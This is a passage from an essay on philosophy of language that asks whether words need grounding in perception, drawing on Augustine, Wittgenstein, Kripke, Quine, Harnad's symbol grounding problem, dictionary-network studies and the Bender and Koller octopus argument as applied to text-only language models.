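# Ostensive Definition and Reference: Do Words Need Grounding in Perception and Action?

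## What it is for a word to refer, and what pointing is meant to do

An ostensive definition explains a word by saying it while pointing to an example of what it stands for. Parents do this with toddlers, and travellers do it in markets. Whether words in general come to refer to things this way is an old question. Discussions of it often begin with a passage from the *Confessions*, written around 400 CE by the North African bishop and theologian Augustine.

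In the *Confessions*, Augustine claims to remember learning to speak. His elders did not teach him words by any set method, he writes in the translation on CCEL, an online library of Christian texts. When they named a thing and turned towards it, he noted that the sound was their name for it. He could tell which thing they meant from their faces, eyes, gestures and tone of voice, which he calls "the natural language, as it were, of all nations". He badly wanted to speak, having failed to get his way with cries and waving limbs. He gradually worked out what words stood for by hearing them repeatedly in different sentences.

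Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind of thing in the world that the word is about (its referent). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives the name "Barack Obama" and the man as an example, and cautions that it may be implausible that all words refer. Names and nouns for kinds are the clear cases, but it is hard to say what "of" or "hello" would refer to.

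Ostensive definition takes place in a pointing game, in which one party points and names, and the other must work out what the name refers to. Suppose Ana speaks little English and has never seen a quince. Her neighbour Tom points to a lumpy yellow fruit on his tree and says "quince", then points to another in the grass and says it again. When he points to an apple, he says something else. Ana now knows, or thinks she knows, what "quince" means.

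### What the gesture does

Cooperrider, in *Fifteen ways of looking at a pointing gesture*, defines pointing as a movement of the body with which someone tries to get another person to attend to a particular thing, the target. This intention distinguishes pointing from looking at a thing, turning to it or reaching for it, which also reveal what a person is attending to but need not be meant for anyone to notice. By this standard Augustine's elders were only partly pointing, since some of what he describes, the glances and the turning of the body, could be the ordinary behaviour of adults while a child watches.

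Cooperrider also distinguishes the target of a pointing gesture from its referent. A driver who points to the fuel gauge may be talking about the fuel, and a person who taps their own chest while saying "we" is talking about several people. Tom's case has the same gap, though less obviously. He pointed at one fruit on one branch, but the word he was teaching covers every quince, and Ana had to infer the kind from the fruit by herself. Wittgenstein (1953) quoted Augustine's passage on the first page of *Philosophical Investigations* to argue that it fits only a small part of language.

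Pointing can also serve to create a name. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a speaker looks at one dog among several, already singled out in the conversation, and says "let this dog be called 'Freddie'". In another, someone looking at a bush says "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'". The branch may hold dozens of insects, but if all but one are too small to see, the name attaches to the one the speaker sees. The speaker's visual experience supplies something the words alone lack, because "the insect on that branch" does not describe a unique insect when the branch holds many. A definition of this kind can add a name for something that nobody could previously have picked out in the language.

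Tom was doing something less ambitious, since English speakers had the word "quince" long before he was born. Wittgenstein reserved "ostensive definition" for cases where the learner can already ask what a thing is called, and used "ostensive teaching" for what adults do with infants. The wider usage of "ostensive definition", which Cooperrider shares, covers both.

### The referent, the rest of the meaning, and what the speaker had in mind

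A word's meaning may include more than its referent. In the standard example, "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is therefore true, but nobody could learn this just by understanding the two names; somebody had to study the sky. If the names meant only their referent, the sentence would mean the same as "Venus is Venus", which we can know without studying the sky.

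The same goes for fruit. Botanists call the quince *Cydonia oblonga*, and Ana would learn something if Tom told her so, even though both names refer to the same species. Tom also associates "quince" with a fruit that is too hard to eat raw, that turns pink when cooked and that his grandmother made into jelly. Ana may share none of these associations and still talk with him about the same fruit. Philosophers disagree about how much of this belongs to the word's meaning. John Stuart Mill's followers hold that a proper name, at least, means nothing beyond its bearer, so they need another explanation of the Venus case.

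Speakers can also refer to something other than what their words refer to. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the example of two people who see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." "Jones" is not a name for Smith in their language, yet in some sense both speakers were talking about Smith. Kripke called Jones the semantic referent, which is determined by the conventions of the language. He called Smith the speaker's referent, the object the speaker wishes to talk about and believes, in this case wrongly, to be what the word stands for.

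Ana does the same a week later, when she sees a pear in Tom's dim kitchen and says "that quince is ripe". She is talking about the pear, but her word "quince" still refers to quinces, which is why Tom can correct her. If the word referred to whatever she had in mind, she could not have misused it.

Not everyone accepts that these are two sorts of reference. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, compares such cases to meaning to email one friend and accidentally emailing another. We don't say that the first friend did get a message in some second sense of "email". Perhaps Ana likewise tried to refer to the pear and failed. Either way, a description of what happened has to mention both the fruit she was looking at and the kind of fruit her word stands for.

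### Three questions that look like one

"How do words hook onto the world?" can mean at least three things: what makes a word refer to what it does, how a learner comes to know what the word refers to, or whether a speaker's utterance on a particular occasion refers to anything. Arguments about reference often shift between these questions, and the answers can differ even for a single word.

"Quince" already referred to quinces before Tom pointed one out to Ana, so his pointing taught her what the word refers to but did not make it refer. When someone names Freddie by pointing, the gesture both creates the link between the name and Freddie and shows it to anyone watching. So even strong evidence that children learn words through pointing leaves open what makes the words refer.

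Suppose Ana mentions quinces to her brother on the phone, and he asks, "What's a quince?" He could not pick one out of a fruit bowl, and in any useful sense he does not know what the word refers to. Still, his question seems to be about quinces, just as someone who has only overheard Feynman's name can ask who Feynman was. So his use of the word seems to refer even though he has barely started learning it.

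Reference can also be in doubt when the speaker knows the words perfectly. Tom points to a fruit and says "that's gone brown" while Ana is looking at her phone. The philosopher Allyson Mount holds that "that" refers only when one object stands out for both speaker and listener, so on her view Tom's "that" refers to nothing. David Kaplan, whose work on such words is the usual starting point, came to think it is enough for the speaker to intend to single out a thing he perceives, so on his view Tom's "that" refers to the fruit.

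Kaplan had earlier held that the gesture itself determines what the speaker refers to. In his 1978 example, a speaker sitting at a desk points back over one shoulder to where a portrait of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has always hung, and calls it a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. But someone has replaced it with a portrait of Spiro Agnew, the American vice president. Kaplan concluded that the speaker had said something false about the picture of Agnew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records no consensus on cases like these. Philosophers disagree about when an utterance refers even when the speaker is an ordinary adult with normal senses, and this is relevant when the speaker is a machine.

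### Five things called grounding

In much of the recent argument, "grounding" broadly means whatever connects a word or an internal state to the world. The term entered this debate through the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. Writers have since used it for several different things, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) sorts into five kinds.

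Referential grounding is whatever links a representation to the thing it represents, as "Paris" is linked to the city. Sensorimotor grounding links a word, or the concept that goes with it, to perception and movement. "Football", for example, is linked to the feel of kicking, the sight of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball. Relational grounding links words to other words, so someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried males has linked "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male". Communicative grounding is how two speakers make sure they have understood each other, as when Ana asks "the yellow one?" and Tom nods. Epistemic grounding links words to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had this kind of grounding in the sense that it answered questions about blood infections from stored facts and rules.

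The two kinds of grounding that matter most here are referential and sensorimotor, because the dispute is largely over whether a system can have one without the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding bears directly on whether a system's words are about the world. Ana's mental image of a quince is one more thing inside Ana, and something must still make it an image of quinces. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them on this but thinks the larger problem is unsolved. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) also agrees but warns against setting relational grounding aside, arguing that if a machine that learns from text refers to anything, it can do so only through relations among words, since people's dealings with the world have left their traces there.

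### A learner that has only text

That machine is a text-only model, a language model trained on written text, with no images, sound or body. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers. From the embeddings of the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make that token a little more probable in that context and the others a little less. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of words or more.

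When a model is trained on the sentence "Quinces are too hard to eat raw", it may at first give "raw" a low probability after "eat", and the adjustment raises it. Nobody tells the model what a quince is, but words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so "quince" should land near "pear" and far from "gearbox". Developers usually then fine-tune the model to make its answers more helpful and accurate. Training involves no quinces or pictures of them. But many of the people who wrote the text had grown, cooked and eaten quinces, so there is a causal route, however long, from the fruit to the model. Much of the disagreement is over whether such a route is enough for the model's words to refer.

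The leading systems of 2026 take in images as well as text. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention robot models trained jointly on camera images, language, the positions of the robot's limbs and records of its movements. A text-only model is thus a limiting case, useful for isolating what text can supply. If its words refer, then words can refer even when a learner has never perceived things or had them pointed out. If they do not, we still need to explain what a camera or an arm would add.

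There are four positions in the field. Harnad and others hold that a system's words are about things only if some of those words connect to things through the system's own senses and actions, and the rest are defined in terms of them. Wittgenstein holds that pointing teaches a word only to someone who has already mastered much of the practice in which people use it. Kripke and the externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and surroundings, so speakers can take over its reference from other people along with the word. A fourth group, which includes Coelho Mollo and Millière, explains reference by the role a word plays among other words, or by the function that training has given an internal state, and holds that neither has to involve the senses.

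## The case that words must be tied to things through perception

Tom could have defined "quince" for Ana instead of pointing. "It's like a pear, but hard and sour" would have taught her a good deal if she already knew "pear", "hard" and "sour". If she didn't, he could have defined those too, but only with more words. The case for perception starts from the observation that this chain of definitions has to end somewhere.

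Bertrand Russell gave an early version of this argument in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He wrote that we know a thing by acquaintance when we are directly aware of it, without inference, and by description when we know only that it is the one thing that fits certain words. Bismarck knew himself by acquaintance, while Russell's readers knew him by a description such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire." Russell claimed that we understand a sentence only if everything in it can be traced back to things we are acquainted with.

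Russell thought Ana would be acquainted with the colour and texture that a quince presents to her, and would know the fruit itself only by description, as whatever causes them. He also allowed acquaintance with some general ideas, so his version does not rest on the senses alone. His account in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940) is closer to ordinary word learning. It separates "object-words", which a person can learn without knowing any other words, from "dictionary-words", which a person learns through definitions. The same word can be either, depending on the learner. "Pentagram" is a dictionary-word for most people, but a child whose house was decorated with pentagrams might learn it by looking.

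With its steps numbered, the argument is this:

1. A definition explains a word by means of other words.
2. It therefore teaches the word only to someone who already knows what those other words refer to.
3. A language has finitely many words, so a learner who keeps looking up the words in each definition eventually comes back to one already looked up.
4. So anyone who knows what any words refer to must have learned some of them without definitions.
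5. The only way to do that is to perceive or handle examples of the thing while learning the word.
6. So anyone who knows what any words refer to has learned some of them through perception and action.

Steps 1 and 3 are hard to dispute. Step 2 is less secure, because it assumes that a learner takes definitions one at a time. Someone with thousands of definitions might work out many words together, as people do when solving a crossword. Step 5 leaves out learners who infer a word's meaning from its use in many sentences, which is roughly how a text-only model learns. The conclusion is about what a learner knows, which may differ from what the learner's words refer to.

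### The Chinese dictionary and the zebra

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, applied the argument to computers. Most artificial intelligence programs of the time were symbol systems, which manipulate marks by explicit rules that depend only on the marks' shapes. A person can interpret the marks as being about horses or taxes, but the interpretation doesn't affect what the program does. Harnad asked how the marks could mean something to the system itself.

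Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters that the reader can't understand. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard, though cryptologists have done something like it with ancient languages, because they already spoke a language and knew something about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language. He added in a footnote that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help. This is his answer to the learner missing from step 5, but he gave no argument for it.

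Harnad's proposal begins with iconic representations, his term for internal copies of the patterns that things produce on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. By comparing these copies, a learner can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. But it can't recognize them as horses this way, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. To recognize horses, it needs a categorical representation, a detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things the learner might confuse with them. He suggested that a neural network could acquire the detector by trial and error, guessing names and adjusting itself when a guess is wrong.

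A learner that has connected "horse" and "stripes" to the world in this way can learn "zebra" from words alone, since a zebra is a horse with stripes. (The Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" amounts to "striped horse".) The learner could then recognise the first zebra it met. In Harnad's terms, "zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two words. He held that some words must be learned directly, though "horse" need not be one of them.

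Harnad thought that words need both a link to the senses and a place in a system of sentences, so the detector alone was not enough. An internal copy of a horse doesn't mean a horse, just as the image in a camera doesn't. Even a name that the learner reliably produces when it sees horses is just a response until the learner can combine it with other names into meaningful sentences.

It isn't obvious that any of this applies to language models, which are neural networks. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Harnad aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, while the philosopher John Searle had directed his similar "Chinese Room" argument of 1980 at neural networks as well. In 1990 Harnad listed escaping the problem as an advantage of neural networks, provided they aren't required to be symbol systems.

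Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, nevertheless holds that the problem applies in full to GPT-4. The paper is mostly a conversation between him and the model, which he treats as text-only, although OpenAI had built it to accept images as well. His concern is that it takes in and produces words with nothing to connect them to things. He argues that such a model lacks indirect as well as direct grounding, because a definition can ground a new word only for someone who has already grounded the words in it. Its words are "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words are parasitic on the lexicographers' grounding.

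The model can still ground words for others. If Ana asks it what a quince is, she can learn the answer and then find one, but on Harnad's account the model's own "quince" is still connected only to other words. He also does not think that attaching a language model to a robot would ground the model's vocabulary. The robot would use the model as a reference book, gaining a word whenever the definition contained words the robot had already learned by dealing with things.

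### How many words a dictionary needs from outside

If only some words need grounding, one can ask how many. Harnad and his collaborators have studied this for years by treating dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word being defined. Here is a dictionary small enough to work through by hand:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| sweet | not sour |
| sour | not sweet |
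| fruit | what is on a tree |
| tree | what fruit is on |
| pear | a sweet fruit |
| quince | a sour pear |
| orchard | where the fruit trees are |

The method counts only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and ignores words such as "not" and "on". A reader who already knows "sour" and "tree" can learn "sweet" from "sour" and "fruit" from "tree". They can then learn "pear" from "sweet" and "fruit", then "quince", and "orchard" from "fruit" and "tree". "Sour" and "tree" therefore form a grounding set, a set of known words from which a reader can learn the rest by looking words up in the right order. "Pear" and "quince" do not, because "sweet" and "sour" are defined in a circle and the reader could learn neither. A grounding set must contain at least one word from every such circle. This dictionary has two circles with no word in common, so its smallest grounding sets have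 two words, and there are four such sets.

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, did this for four real English dictionaries. They first removed every word that appears in no definition, and repeated this step until no such words were left. In the toy dictionary, this removes "quince" and "orchard", and then "pear", which appeared only in the definition of "quince". They call the remaining words the Kernel, which in this example consists of "sweet", "sour", "fruit" and "tree".

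They then looked for the smallest set of words that includes one from every circle. A real dictionary has a great many overlapping circles, and no known method is fast in all cases. The researchers set up an optimisation problem in which each word w gets a number x(w), which is 1 if the word is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The computer makes the sum of all the x(w) as small as possible, on condition that the x(w) in each circle add up to at least 1. There are too many circles to list at the start, so it adds them to the conditions as needed. For the two larger dictionaries it ran for several days and found sets close to the smallest possible.

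| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

So about one and a half per cent of the words are enough to reach all the others through definitions. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners of English, and their publishers intended to define everything with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. The researchers found that neither dictionary kept to that limit, but that fewer than 500 words would have been enough.

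These figures depend on drastic simplifications. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar, so "not sour" counts the same as "sour". Even with "not" restored, someone who knew only "sour" and "tree" might call salt sweet and take a bird's nest for a fruit. The 373 words therefore let a reader reach every other word through definitions, but not necessarily recognise what each word refers to. Harnad replies that a definition only has to separate the things the learner is likely to confuse, and that one can add more words whenever a new confusion arises.

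Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think people learn words through both the senses and definitions all their lives, rather than learning 373 words by looking and touching and the rest from definitions. They insist only that the process must start with the senses. If so, we would expect the words from which the rest can be defined to be concrete and learned early. They are learned earlier and are more frequent than the rest, though the differences are modest. The results on concreteness are inconsistent. Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2009), in *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space*, reported that Kernel words were more concrete than the rest. The later papers divide the Kernel into a large, densely connected Core and a surrounding layer of "Satellites". Picard, Lord and colleagues (2013), in *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon*, found the Satellites less concrete, while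 the 2014 study found them more concrete and the Core about as concrete as the rest of the dictionary.

These studies support step 4 of the argument but do not affect step 5. Any finite dictionary that defines all its words contains circular definitions, so a reader must learn some words from outside it. Network analysis can show how many words a reader must learn this way, but not whether perception is the only way to learn them.

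### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used a thought experiment to apply the argument to language models. They claim that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, even in principle. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what people intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language.

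Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict B's replies to A. It also notices that some words turn up in similar contexts and guesses that they are interchangeable. But if someone laid a coconut and a mango in front of it, it couldn't tell which was the "coconut".

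Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This goes well at first, because much of what A sends is small talk and O can reply with the kind of thing B used to say. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O can't build one, since it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it can send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that in this case only A is giving the reply a meaning.

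Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O fails here because it has no previous conversation to imitate, and to invent an answer it would have to know what sticks and bears are. Bender and Koller observe that A would now discover the deception, if A survived the attack.

Bender and Koller gave much the same request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies would not have helped. A current model will give sensible advice about bears and sticks. O had heard only two people, whereas the current model's training text includes hunting manuals, wildlife guides and many accounts of people meeting bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice is good because its human authors knew about bears, and that A still supplies the meaning. That may be right, but then the failure with the bear no longer supports their claim about meaning.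 They are left with the claim that form alone can't provide meaning, however well the system answers.

O is better placed than a text-only model in one respect, because it can see, touch and eat things in the sea. It therefore resembles the cryptologist in the difficult version of Harnad's story, whereas a text-only model has only the equivalent of the Chinese dictionary and library.

### What Merrill and colleagues proved

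Text might also contain clues about what its words stand for. Programmers often write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", and since they usually write tests that pass, a reader who saw enough of them might work out what the code does. Readers can also learn from ordinary sentences such as "this cat is the cat that Mary owns" that two expressions refer to the same thing. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much meaning a perfect learner could work out from clues like these.

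In their set-up, every expression e has a value in each context κ, where the context is the text around it. They write the value ⟦e | κ⟧. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets the right answer. This is far more generous than reading text. The learner must use the answers to turn each expression into a representation, μ(e). A second program, δ, which can't ask any questions, then has to tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context:

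⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) answers yes.

The learner succeeds only if δ is right about every pair of expressions in every context where both make sense.

Their first theorem is that this is always possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order and asks whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first that does and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. For both "2+6" and "4+4" it stops at "8", so they get the same number. The learner always stops, because the expression itself is somewhere on the list.

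The learner has found out which expressions have the same value. But the number it gives to "8" is a position in a list, and that position could equally stand for any other value that behaved in the same way. Merrill and colleagues accept this, and write that if understanding a word means identifying an object in the world, an ungrounded system can't do it. They were testing the weaker ability to tell which expressions have the same value.

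Their second theorem is that for some languages even this is impossible. They constructed a family of small programming languages that differ only in a secret number m, which may be infinite. Each program contains a finite number n and a function that returns "True" if n is less than m. To represent the function correctly, the learner has to find m. Suppose it asks whether the function equals "True" for various values of n up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. Then m could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. If the learner stops there, it will produce the same representation in both cases. But when n is 5,000 the function returns "True" in one language and "False" in the other, so δ must be wrong about one of them. The learner can ask more questions, but it has to stop at some point, and the same problem will then arise with a larger number.

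The result depends on allowing infinitely many candidates for m and no errors. If n could never exceed a million, about twenty well-chosen questions would be enough to find m, or to show that m lies above the limit. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect natural languages to be harder. They leave open what happens if the learner may make some mistakes.

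Perception also seems unlikely to help. A person who runs these programs and sees "True" printed a thousand times still can't tell whether m is infinite or 1,001 unless someone tells them what m is. So the second theorem shows that a finite number of observations can't settle an infinite range of possibilities, whether the observations come from sight or text.

The first theorem seems to apply to real models as well as ideal ones. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that language models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language could reliably compare and evaluate those expressions. Models did much worse when the language was not transparent but everything else was the same.

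### Every learner, or someone in the community?

Even if steps 1 to 6 are correct, "perception" may need a broad reading. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a program can ground symbols without a body, provided it acts in some environment outside the symbols and gets consistent feedback. They describe an agent that edits files, runs code and browses the internet. Such an agent interacts with files and error messages much as Ana does with fruit, so its word "file" might be grounded. But this may not be enough to ground "quince". In the toy dictionary, a reader who knows only "orchard" can't work out any of the other words, and an agent that starts from "file" and "error" may be in a similar position with words for fruit.

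Harnad doesn't require a learner to have perceived everything it can talk about, because it can also learn from other people's experience. In an example he and his colleagues use, a starving person has to choose between edible mushrooms and poisonous ones that look very similar. Someone who knows the difference says that the striped grey ones are poisonous, so the hungry person doesn't have to risk eating one to find out. Harnad requires only that the hearer already know "striped" and "grey", because otherwise the warning would be useless.

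That is a good reason to think the hearer needs some grounded words to understand, but a weaker reason to think the hearer needs them to refer. Ana's brother can ask about quinces even if he has only overheard the word. The usual explanation, which the externalists develop, is that his word gets its referent from the people he heard it from. Similarly, if a misprint in a dictionary described quinces as blue, the dictionary would contain a false statement about quinces, even though it can't perceive them. Harnad almost concedes this by using the word "parasitic". If a book's words are parasitic on the lexicographers' grounding, they have some connection with quinces, even if only through the lexicographers.

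The argument does support the claim that someone in a community must have perceived or handled things in the world. If nobody ever had, it is hard to see how the community's words could be about quinces rather than anything else that fits the same pattern of sentences.

One could reply that each person has to supply the content of words for themselves. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, describe a word as an index into a codebook that a community shares. On their account, text contains the indices and the relations among them, and each receiver's senses supply the content. But they also cite a study of common nouns such as "penguin" that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people, most of whom assumed that everyone else shared theirs. These people presumably all use "penguin" for the same birds. If so, the content each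 person supplies can't be all that makes the word refer to penguins.

The octopus clearly lacks knowledge, since it can't tell a coconut from a mango and wouldn't know what to do with either. It is less clear whether the octopus also lacks reference. Suppose A asks, "Did you eat the coconut?" and O sends back "Yes". By the conventions of English, the message is about a coconut, and it is false. The word "coconut" has what Kripke calls its semantic referent, whoever or whatever sent the message. But this would also be true if an electrical fault in the cable had produced the "Yes", so it doesn't show that O was referring to anything.

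Unlike the faulty cable, Ana's brother wants to use "quince" as other people do, and he knows that it's a word for something. He also learned thousands of other words by dealing with the things they stand for. O may have the first advantage, if it has worked out that A and B are talking about a world it can't see, but it doesn't have the second. Every human example of borrowed reference involves someone who has both, so we can't learn from such examples whether the first would be enough.

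## The case that pointing cannot fix a meaning by itself

The argument from dictionaries concludes that a learner picks up their first words by perceiving examples of what the words stand for, but it doesn't explain how an example teaches a word. When Tom points to a yellow fruit and says "quince", Ana takes the word to name a kind of fruit. But his pointing doesn't rule out that the word names that one fruit, its colour, or the number one.

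### Pencils, nuts and chess pieces

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to Cambridge students in 1933 and 1934, Wittgenstein imagines explaining a nonsense word, "tove", by pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". A hearer could take this to mean that the thing is a pencil, or that it is round, or wood, or one, or hard. A hearer who guesses "wood" could follow the pointing correctly and still misunderstand the word.

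He then considered the objection that all these interpretations are English words, so perhaps only someone who already speaks a language could choose among them. He thought this was right only if interpreting a definition means translating it. Suppose you show a banjo to someone who has never seen one and tell them its name. The word "guitar" may come into their head, or a picture, or nothing. Then you ask them to pick a banjo out of a pile of instruments. If they pick a mandolin, we say they took "banjo" to mean any stringed instrument. What people do with a word shows how they understood its definition, so even a learner with no words can misunderstand one.

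In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone pointing to two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". He calls this definition perfectly exact, yet the hearer may think "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. Saying "This number is called 'two'" prevents the mistake if the hearer knows the word "number". If not, the teacher has to explain that word too, using other words. Wittgenstein rejects the conclusion that there is no last definition, comparing it to saying that a road has no last house because somebody could always build another. Whether the hearer needs the word "number" at all depends on the hearer and the circumstances.

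He concludes that an ostensive definition explains a word "when the overall role of the word in language is clear". Someone who knows how people use colour words, and that "sepia" is one, can learn its meaning from one brown sample. In the same way, "This is the king" explains a chess piece to someone who knows the game and lacks only the shape of the king. The place for the word must be "already prepared". Shawver, in *Aphorism 31-38 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, compares this to pointing at a tumour on an X-ray, which doesn't help a person who hasn't learned to read X-rays.

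Wittgenstein accepted that pointing can help teach a word, but he thought its effect depends on what else the learner knows or has been trained to do. He did not think ostensive definition was worse than defining words by other words, since a hearer can misunderstand those definitions too. Nor must the learner know the rules in words. Someone might be ready for "This is the king" because they have picked up board games by watching. In his story of a builder who calls out "slab" to an assistant, children learn the word partly because adults point to slabs and say it, and partly by learning to fetch a slab at the call. He wrote that with different training, the same pointing would have produced a quite different understanding. He compared this to a lever that works the brake only because the rest of the mechanism is there.

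One could reply that the learner only has to guess whether the teacher is pointing to the colour, the shape or the number, but Wittgenstein asked what pointing to a colour consists in. Tom moves his finger to point to a different book, but he may keep it still when he points to a book's colour and then to its shape. He may trace the outline to attend to the shape, or cover it with his hand to attend to the colour, but often he does neither, and people matching paint do something different again from people asking for the blue book. Even if Tom always traced the outline when he meant the shape, and Ana knew it, she could still apply the word to the wrong things afterwards. We say that Tom pointed to the shape because of what happened before and after. Wittgenstein thought that when we can't find a bodily act that makes the difference, we are tempted to suppose a mental one.

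Ana's case shows how much ordinary circumstances can make up for this. Tom pointed to a second quince, so the word was not a name for the first. He called an apple something else, so the word didn't mean "fruit". A few more examples of different sizes and ripeness would rule out most of the other interpretations, because round things, wooden things and pencils are different collections. If these were the only rival interpretations, pointing would be a slow and fallible way to teach words for things, but it would usually work.

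### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that some rival meanings of a word cannot be separated by any amount of pointing. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist working on a language that nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word out on other occasions and finds that people agree to it when, and only when, a rabbit is in view. "Gavagai" might mean "rabbit", but it might instead apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, which are brief segments of a rabbit's existence. Whenever someone points to a rabbit, they also point to an undetached rabbit part and a rabbit stage, so the linguist's evidence so far fits all three meanings equally well.

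It seems easy to find out which is right by asking more questions. The linguist could point to the ear and then the tail and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the answer is yes, the word can't mean "rabbit part", since an ear is not a tail. But to ask this, the linguist must already have decided which expression in the language means "the same". The *Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, in its article *Quine, Willard Van Orman*, points out that where one translator writes "Is this the same rabbit as that?", another could write "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" Other questions allow the same treatment:

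| Question, with the answer | If "gavagai" means rabbit | If it means undetached rabbit part | If it means rabbit stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing to ear, then tail: "The same gavagai?" Yes. | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Is this part of the same rabbit as that? | Is this a stage in the same series as that? |
| With one animal present: "How many gavagais?" One. | How many rabbits are there? | How many rabbits do these parts make up? | How many series do these stages belong to? |
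| Pointing to the white foot of a brown animal: "A white gavagai?" No. | Is this a white rabbit? | Is this part of a white rabbit? | Is this a stage of a white rabbit? |

The answer in each row is correct in every column. A translator who gives "gavagai" an odd meaning can still fit these answers by giving odd meanings to "same", "how many" and "white".

Quine also used an example from Japanese, where a speaker counting oxen puts a small word called a classifier with the numeral. A translator can treat the classifier as part of the numeral, so that the noun applies to each ox, or treat it like "head" in "five head of cattle", so that the noun is a word for cattle in bulk. The whole phrase means five oxen either way.

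Quine called this the inscrutability of reference, though in *Pursuit of Truth* (1992) he said that "indeterminacy" would have been a better word. On his view, there is no hidden fact for the linguist to miss. He held that the linguist can still firmly translate "Gavagai", taken as a whole sentence, as "Lo, a rabbit". The linguist can learn when to say it by watching when speakers agree to it, but this doesn't settle what the word "gavagai" refers to.

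A linguist will choose "rabbit" as the translation, and Quine thought this sensible. He reasoned that the speakers had to learn their language as children, so it is unlikely to be needlessly complicated, and that a translator should assume other people think much as we do unless there is evidence against it. Still, he concluded that the translator "is bound to impose about as much as he discovers". But if people everywhere find rabbits more natural to talk about than rabbit stages, that looks like ordinary evidence about what the speakers mean. Similarly, a doctor who assumes that a patient's heart is on the left isn't imposing anything on the patient, but relying on what is true of nearly everyone.

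Quine would not have accepted the comparison. He held that the meaning of words includes nothing beyond what one can gather from people's behaviour in observable circumstances, because children have nothing else to learn from. Critics said that his doubts about translation followed from this behaviourism, and he agreed. Those who think that facts about a speaker's mind or brain also help determine meaning can resist his doubts, but they still have to find those facts.

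Quine didn't think his argument should worry English speakers talking about rabbits. As long as we take our own language at face value, he wrote, "rabbit" denotes rabbits, "whatever they are". But we could still translate English into itself in perverse ways. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related argument by reshuffling the referents of every word at once.

### Which kind did the speaker name?

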